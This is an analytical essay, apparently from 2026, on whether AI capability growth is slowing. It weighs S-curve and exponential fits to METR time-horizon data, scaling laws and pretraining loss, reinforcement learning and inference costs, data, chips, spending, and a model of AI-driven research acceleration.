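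Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This held whether Epoch AI counted every record-breaking model or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study can't give a precise growth rate.

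None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and six can only show progress that is steady or speeding up. Only the two that allow separate lines could have shown a slowdown, and on three measures they showed progress speeding up. The study is therefore good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but it did not test whether progress will level off later.

It is also unclear how much of the speed-up came from reasoning. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for running models. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, months before o1-preview.

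WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of setting. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses language models' estimates to convert the scores into human working time, also found that one curve fits all the results from June 2023 to February 2026.

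### Why the gains concentrate where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A computer can grade maths answers and code almost for free, and a few servers can check millions of short programs in a day. For research proposals, a hundred experts grading 20 each would produce 2,000 grades a day. The experts would often disagree, and nobody would know for months which projects had worked. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm.

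AI improved quickly in subjects where answers can be checked. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the International AI Safety Report, reported in October 2025 that the best score had risen since January from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath and from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of these gains came without larger training runs.

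Progress is harder to judge on work that can't be checked so neatly, but it has continued. Among real research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours, agents finished 13% alone in March 2026 and 35% in October. In March they had finished only 23% of tasks half that length, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Agents may have become much more likely to finish a long task without becoming reliable on short ones.

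### The statistical case for a plateau

The most developed argument that AI progress is about to level off uses METR's data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) first fits a single S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was written.

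Their second model divides capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d. The base part, b, represents the model's gains from pretraining and other ordinary training. The reasoning part, r, represents its gains from learning to reason, and is zero for models without that training. Both b and r are S-curves that run from 0 to 1, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part matters.

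With made-up constants of 10 minutes for γ₁ and 20 for γ₂, a model with b = 0.9 and no reasoning has a horizon of 9 minutes. If its reasoning is half developed (r = 0.5), the horizon is 9 × 11 = 99 minutes. The horizon can never pass 10 × 21 = 210 minutes. The base model and reasoning terms multiply because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much more useful.

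The argument for a plateau rests on the idea that a technology improves fastest soon after its introduction. According to Ge and colleagues, larger models and more data brought exponential gains until the cost became prohibitive. They argue that reasoning then kept total capability rising, which hid the slowdown. If gains from reasoning also level off and no comparable breakthrough follows, total capability will level off too. In their fit, the base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

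The mean squared error on the 15 models was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say this comparison is unfair, because the methods minimise different kinds of error and their two-part model has more constants to adjust. They also tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, which Epoch AI did not do. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are. A later version for the ICML machine learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

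METR rejects S-curves because their ceilings are hard to estimate from early data and because it has seen no sign of slowing. Ge and colleagues report that METR's S-curve fit put the inflection far in the future, while theirs put it in the past. The two fits probably disagree because they count errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fit their single S-curve to the horizons themselves, so a 30-minute error on a model with a 2.5-hour horizon adds 900 squared minutes to the total, while predicting eight minutes for GPT-4 instead of four adds only 16. Their inflection date of June 2025 therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of models from 2025.

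### How the forecast fared

A simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling its value there gives roughly the ceiling that the single curve predicted. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates for the models on either side of June 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The predicted ceiling should therefore be about three to four hours.

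Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it. METR published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data do not include that estimate. METR's interval, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this one result could not refute the curve.

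The models METR measured later provide a stronger test, but METR had changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five to six hours. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are close to that level, with horizons between 5.7 and 6.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added 11 days after the date on the paper, is at 12 hours, though the bottom of its interval is 5.3. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, is at 17.4 hours, and the bottom of its interval is 8.5. METR distrusts measurements that high, but its doubt is mainly about how much longer the true horizon could be. By May 2026 the single S-curve no longer fit the measurements, mainly because of the Mythos result.

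Mythos was not clear proof of an acceleration either. Todd had used Anthropic's internal index to predict a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six, but METR later measured 17.4 and 3.1 hours. Todd had thought a jump would most likely be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. The other two possible explanations Todd gave were that AI had learned general skills for long tasks and that it was speeding up Anthropic's research. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI and that success half the time is a low bar.

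The two-part model is harder to test, because it makes almost the same forecast as METR's exponential until July 2026. By then the best models were near the top of METR's scale, so there are no reliable measurements to compare with the predicted plateau. The other evidence is against it. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a separate METR study earlier that month found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks. OpenAI's pretraining results also improved steeply during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a base part whose growth peaked in 2024.

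### Why an S-curve looks exponential until late

Some algebra shows why fitting curves can't settle the matter sooner. In the logistic formula, y = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), the 1 hardly matters while y is far below the ceiling, K, so y is close to the exponential E = (K/A)·e^(rt). The S-curve can be written in terms of this exponential. Since A·e^(−rt) equals K/E,

y = K/(1 + K/E) = KE/(K + E).

The proportion by which the S-curve falls short of its early exponential is then

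1 − y/E = 1 − K/(K + E) = E/(K + E) = y/K.

So an S-curve is below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has already reached.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall against the early exponential | Doublings left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.15 |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often makes its time horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An S-curve does not fall to half the exponential it first followed until its midpoint, when it has one doubling left. The note also finds that other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. An S-curve is about that far below the exponential when it is a third of the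 way to its ceiling.

Averaging several models gives a better test than using one. If the errors in four models' horizons were independent, the uncertainty in their average would shrink from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 1.4, and we could begin to detect a 30% shortfall. Errors shared by all recent models, such as wrong estimates of how long the longest tasks take people, would not average out. We also have to estimate the early exponential trend from the same noisy data, which adds uncertainty.

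A reanalysis posted online, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The 50% horizon reaches a month of work in September 2028 with steady growth and in November 2027 with the fastest curve. With the S-shaped curve, it almost never does. METR suggested in reply that results going back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly faster growth, but the reanalysis still could not distinguish the shapes after adding the older models.

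### What earlier false alarms show

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must eventually flatten, but argues that this doesn't tell us when. Year after year, energy forecasters predicted that solar power's growth would level off, but it continued at the same rate. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon stabilize in countries where they then kept falling. Alexander puts the S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues first in this list of mistakes, because the next model to come out was far above the predicted curve.

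Alexander recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T about 7. By this formula, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two.

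The 22% depends on the starting date. It falls to 18% if the count starts with GPT-1, which Alexander places in 2017, and rises to about 50% if it starts with the faster trend that began in early 2024, which most forecasts extend. The formula also assumes a particular probability distribution, and Alexander admits to not knowing what that assumption would mean for AI. The rule treats the present as a random moment in the life of the trend, but people tend to start arguing about a trend when it is growing unusually fast. The examples are also hand-picked, and the same essay's chart of the airspeed record levels off.

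Alexander's main point holds despite these objections. Growth must end some day, but that is no evidence that it is ending now, so anyone who predicts a plateau needs a reason for its timing. Alexander also says that understanding what drives a trend is better than any rule of thumb. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast the peak of an epidemic.

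### Growth from techniques that each flatten

The reason Ge and colleagues give is that reasoning is a single technique with its own limits. The same formula shows how growth can continue even when every technique has limits. Suppose each technique multiplies capability by 1 + 9·r(t), where r is an S-curve from 0 to 1, so that each eventually brings a tenfold gain. Suppose also that there are only three techniques, arriving two years apart.

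| Year | First technique | Second | Third | Capability (product) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 3.3 | – |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10 | ×3.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 32 | ×3.1 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 99 | ×3.1 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 300 | ×3.0 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 725 | ×2.4 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 950 | ×1.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 993 | ×1.05 |

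Capability roughly triples every year up to year 5, even though the first technique is nearly exhausted by year 3. Growth then collapses within two years because no new technique has followed the third. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all after that.

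For exponential growth to stay steady, new techniques must arrive at regular intervals and each must multiply capability by the same factor. Growth slows if the gaps get longer, the multipliers get smaller, or new techniques add to capability instead of multiplying it. For example, three techniques that each added ten units would take capability from 0 to 10, 20 and then 30, which is linear growth.

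According to Alexander, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, starting with propellers. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better kind took over. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stayed there because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

In AI, new techniques have so far arrived to replace older ones. Bengio and colleagues take the gains of 2025, which needed little extra scale, as a sign that there are more techniques to find, and they think continued improvement is more likely than a plateau. Ge and colleagues in effect reply that a run of breakthroughs does not guarantee another, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one is coming. The capability curve would be little help in judging this. If a fourth technique were on schedule in the table above, it would have raised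 capability by only 5% in year 5 but sevenfold by year 8.

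## Are compute, data and money running into diminishing returns?

Much of the improvement in AI so far has come from bigger training runs, more text, more chips and more money. If increasing each of these now yields less improvement than it used to, a plateau could be close even though the capability curves show no sign of one.

### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, a language model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. OpenAI reports the same quantity as "log-perplexity".

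Scaling laws link the loss to the compute used in training. The usual form is

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

C is the training compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, can't be predicted. The second term is the reducible part of the loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. In early measurements on language models, α was about 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving it takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

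The table assumes a floor of 0.5 and a reducible part that starts at 0.5. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens.

| Training compute | Reducible part | Total loss | Typical chance given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.946 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.897 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.854 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.315 | 0.815 | 44% |

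The fourth tenfold increase in scale costs a thousand times as much as the first and lowers the loss by less. Diminishing returns have therefore been part of scaling laws from the start. Developers kept building larger models because the abilities that came with each small drop in loss seemed worth the price.

### Why small gains in loss can matter a lot

Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a long word or the closing bracket in a line of code. A few depend on understanding something difficult. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability it gives that token from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to solve the problem, yet its average loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. Large models have already learned the easy tokens, so more of their remaining improvement probably comes from the hard ones. OpenAI expects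 progress in loss to look slower as models approach the lowest possible loss, with each smaller gain bringing a larger increase in intelligence.

Small gains in accuracy per step also make a large difference over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.5% it is 61%.

The same reasoning allows for disappointments, because a model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting things nobody cares about, such as how a programmer lays out comments. Scaling laws forecast loss well but usefulness poorly, because no formula converts loss into abilities. OpenAI admits that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

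### The stall after GPT-4

In late 2024 many people in the industry came to believe that pretraining had hit a wall. The rumours mixed up the claim that the loss no longer fell as scaling laws predicted with the claim that it still did, but that the resulting models were not useful enough to justify their cost.

GPT-4.5 (February 2025) fits the second claim much better. OpenAI trained it with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and later discontinued it, although its gains matched the scaling laws. xAI trained a model with even more compute, and it ranked only about fifth among its rivals. Other developers mostly stopped making their everyday models larger. Nearly three years after GPT-4, outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's leading model at only about twice GPT-4's.

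Hardware explains part of the stall. Developers have to run models for customers as well as train them, and a very large model is slow and expensive to run on a server whose memory can't hold it comfortably. The eight-chip Nvidia servers common until 2025 had about 1 terabyte of fast memory. The 72-chip systems that replaced them have 14 to 20 terabytes, and a group of Google's latest chips has about 50. Larger models therefore became practical in 2026, which suggests that the stall was partly temporary.

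OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in November 2026, shows the stall and its end. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines OpenAI's figures with Kaplan's, which appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by IT之家.

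| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Model behind the new mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | – |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. Similarly, the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about the models people were using, but wrong if they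 concluded that AI had stalled.

The loss hardly changed until late 2025, then fell steeply. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once their loss reached about 0.76. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

### How fast the loss is falling now

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change of pace for METR. They plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

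The "seven times" figure compares the current rate with an average over a quick improvement and a long pause. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them, in a year or less. It is now falling at most about twice as fast as it did then. In the two years between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by only 0.008, and the current rate is nearly 40 times as fast as that.

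Even so, more compute alone can't easily explain the fall. If the floor were zero, which is impossible but would make the loss easiest to reduce, going from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year would take about 45 times the compute with an exponent of 0.05. A higher floor would require far more. Better methods or better data must have caused much of the fall, unless the true exponent is much larger than 0.05.

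In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is a backlog of research improvements. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements, along with compute it had not yet used, in several successive training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

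Rough arithmetic supports gw. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, two years of them make it nine times as efficient. A run with five times the compute would bring the total to 45, the same factor as in the zero-floor calculation. The match is partly a coincidence, since the real floor is above zero, but a backlog could still produce much of the fall. In that case the present rate would not last. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, but adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

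Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and all of it comes from the company's own code. The small size matters less, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one raises the loss for all of them. Testing only on code is a bigger problem, because a model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better without necessarily getting better at anything else.

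The published figures also may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, each token contains more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a loss of 0.947 instead of 0.90. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4. With a correction of this size, the loss would have fallen more than 50% faster before 2026, and METR's ratio would be closer to four or five than to seven. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, unless the tokenizer changed again.

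Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has provided a partial check from outside OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company can evidently reach losses well below 0.9, but we can't tell from a shared test set whether both companies have merely become better at code.

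Nobody knows where the floor is either. If the whole drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 came from ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.05 implies a floor of about 0.60, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. An exponent of 0.1 implies a floor of about 0.745, which would put OpenAI's 0.70 out of reach. Too few models are on record to tell these cases apart.

### Is reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

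Reinforcement learning kept capability rising while pretraining stalled. Scaling it up took little extra compute at first because it started from a tiny share of the total. The table is based on a hypothetical pretraining run that uses 100 units of compute.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | ×1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | ×1.8 |
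| 1,000 | 1,100 | ×5.5 |

If reinforcement learning starts at about 1% of the cost of pretraining, a company can scale it up a hundredfold while only doubling its total bill. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by more than nine. Some observers think the cheap stage is almost over. On one reading, reinforcement learning already cost nearly as much as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, in mid-2025, and possibly for GPT-5. In that case, scaling it up would have brought METR's long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. A more generous estimate left room for a tenfold increase before the two were equal, and another after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a much larger run.

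Capability scores offer some evidence on whether returns are diminishing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still receiving new comments, looks at each company's best models on the ECI separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and progress at the frontier is not four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether Anthropic's speed-up is anything other than the gain from reasoning, arriving a year later.

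If so, two doublings are not enough reason to expect a third. But there is no sign in the data that the gain is wearing off. After its jump in speed, OpenAI's line stayed roughly straight, whereas after a one-time gain in level it would have returned to its old slope. Larger pretraining runs also make room for more reinforcement learning. If pretraining grows from 100 units to 1,000, a reinforcement learning run of 1,000 units again only doubles the total. The restart of pretraining in 2026 has therefore probably postponed this limit, at a much higher cost.

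### The cost of running models

Reasoning models use compute on intermediate steps every time they answer, so a developer can raise a benchmark score by letting a model write more, without improving the model. Ord argues that the cost of AI agents is rising exponentially as their time horizons grow, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. METR reportedly budgeted more than $100 a run for GPT-5, about what it would pay a human tester, at $50 an hour, for a task as long as GPT-5's time horizon. Most runs cost less than the budget.

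Redwood Research takes the opposite view in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, where "inference" means running a finished model. One check raised in the discussion of that post is to compare how quickly inference costs and the horizon double. If both double every five months, a task that is twice as long costs twice as much for both the AI and a person, so the AI's cost relative to the person's stays the same.

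The argument depends on that ratio. Suppose an agent costs 5% as much as a person on the longest tasks it can do, and that its horizon doubles every five months while its cost doubles every four.

| Months | Horizon | Cost per task | Cost relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1 | ×1 | 5% |
| 20 | ×16 | ×32 | 10% |
| 40 | ×256 | ×1,024 | 20% |
| 60 | ×4,096 | ×32,768 | 40% |

If costs grow somewhat faster than horizons, the advantage here would take years to disappear, but an agent that starts at 50% would lose it after 20 months. Ord's examples are models near the 50% case, so the two sides may partly be describing different models.

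Once AI has an ability, the price of that level of ability also falls quickly, by about 90% a year on one estimate. At that rate, an agent that first does a job at ten times the cost of a person would match the person's cost a year later, and one that starts at a hundred times would take two years. High running costs would then delay the use of new abilities without stopping their development. Delays of this length matter more for jobs than for whether AI has reached a plateau.

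### Text and expert-made tasks

Developers have increased the amount of text they use for pretraining faster than people write new text. How much this matters depends on how much of past progress came from data. Patel and Han (2026) tested that share with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 calculations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

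Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, datasets drew on the whole internet, and trained programs chose the text most likely to help a model.

If data has been the main driver of AI progress, that progress could stall when the data runs out, since nobody is producing another internet's worth. Patel and Han raise this possibility but say they have no particular reason to expect it. Their models also used about ten million times less compute than a frontier model. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully selected data than large models, which can absorb almost anything. Patel and Han credit design improvements with making very large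 training runs work at all, which their test could not measure.

Developers have two main ways around a shortage of training text. They can train on the same text several times, but Patel and Han cite research in which dozens of passes over a small, carefully chosen collection worked worse than training on a larger, less tidy one. They can also use synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. AI companies use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace human writing. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 suggests that data was not yet a binding limit for the company.

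Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. These are scarce, and experts have to build many of them. If each task took an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million, which a large AI company can afford. But longer tasks cost more, and extra spending helps little when work is hard to check, so a shortage of good tasks would slow progress more on long or hard-to-check work.

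### Chips, electricity and spending

Todd noted in 2026 that compute prices might be trending upwards, as we would expect if better algorithms raised the value of each chip faster than factories could add chips. Rising prices are a sign of scarcity but also of strong demand, and they would fall if buyers thought extra compute was no longer worth buying.

Electricity sets a harder limit on growth at the recent pace. Companies have been building campuses that draw about one gigawatt for a single AI developer, such as the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Suppose a developer trains its best model on a whole campus, increases compute fivefold each year, and gets 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year. Its power needs grow about 3.6-fold a year, from 1 gigawatt to 13 after two years and 163 after four. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. Fivefold growth could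 continue for a few years from that starting point, but hardly for ten.

But few models are near that starting point. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that number. Some of the best models in the world are therefore well below the size that the largest sites allow, and developers can still train larger models by using a bigger share of the compute they have.

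Money may run short sooner. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) total as much as $740 billion for 2026, about 80% more. Another three years of 80% growth would bring annual spending to $4.3 trillion in 2029, about a seventh of current US GDP. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that capital spending had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

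Investors will pay for more compute as long as they expect enough revenue from it. Todd found that the revenue of the leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, but thought that Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's overall rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. If spending on compute merely stayed level, the stock of chips would keep growing, but its growth rate would fall over several years. A company that buys 100 units of chips every year has 100, then 200, 300 and 400, so its stock doubles, then grows by half and then by a third.

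### What would happen if compute growth slowed?

Better algorithms and data would still improve AI if compute stopped growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI estimates that it halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it falls fourfold each year, or by half every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it falls threefold each year, or by half every seven and a half months.

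These estimates agree closely, but the rate may not be fixed. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, which is less than a doubling each year, or a halving time of about 13 months. Their test covers only public methods and small pretrained models, so it probably understates what the leading companies have achieved.

We can roughly estimate a slowdown by multiplying compute by efficiency to get "effective compute", and assuming that capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor. Compute for the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows how long the same 15-fold gain would take in other cases.

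| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Time for a 15-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| ×5 | ×3 | 12 months |
| ×2.2 | ×3 | 17 months |
| none | ×3 | 30 months |
| none | ×1.7 | 59 months |

In the second row, compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, and progress is about 30% slower. If compute stops growing, progress continues at about 40% of its former speed. In the last row, efficiency gains also slow by half, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and progress drops to a fifth of its former speed. This last assumption matters most and is the hardest to check, since compute and research spending have grown together throughout the period the estimates cover.

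The years after GPT-4 were a partial test of slower compute growth. The compute behind OpenAI's everyday models grew much less than fivefold a year and their pretraining loss barely moved, yet their capability scores rose faster than before. This was because developers had a new method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was cheap to expand and had hardly been used. If compute growth slowed when no such method was available, the results would probably look more like the lower rows of the table.

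## Does AI's own work on AI research keep progress going?

AI companies now use their own models to look for better ways to build models. Better models speed up this research, which then produces better models sooner. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reports that experts disagree sharply about where this loop leads. Some expect it to squeeze several years of progress into one. Others expect the speed-up to meet obstacles soon, because new algorithms get harder to find or because software progress depends on chips, which are harder to scale up than software.

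### When the loop sustains itself

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that needs no extra chips or people. Each improvement makes the AI that does the research more productive, but it also uses up an idea. For example, a company can benefit only once from removing duplicated text from its training data.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency is the amount of research it does per chip. A round is one doubling of the total research ever done, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles per round. Each round takes twice as much work as the one before, but efficiency is 2^r times higher, so the round lasts 2/2^r times as long. The table starts with a 12-month round.

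| Round | Length if r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Length if r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | ×1.4 | 12 months | ×2.8 |
| 2 | 17 months | ×2 | 8.5 months | ×8 |
| 3 | 24 months | ×2.8 | 6 months | ×23 |

If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving, but each round takes longer than the last. If r is 1, every round takes 12 months and doubles efficiency, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, growth resembles the hyperbolic curve, with infinitely many rounds in about 41 months. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each doubling of research brings at least one doubling of efficiency, and it speeds up only if each doubling brings more than that.

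### Efficiency and capability

This simple case assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (October 2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability, in a narrower sense than usual, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

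Because research tasks depend on one another, the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and X and L are the amounts of AI and human labour, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another, where zero means it can't at all. The table uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 and gives research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

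| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
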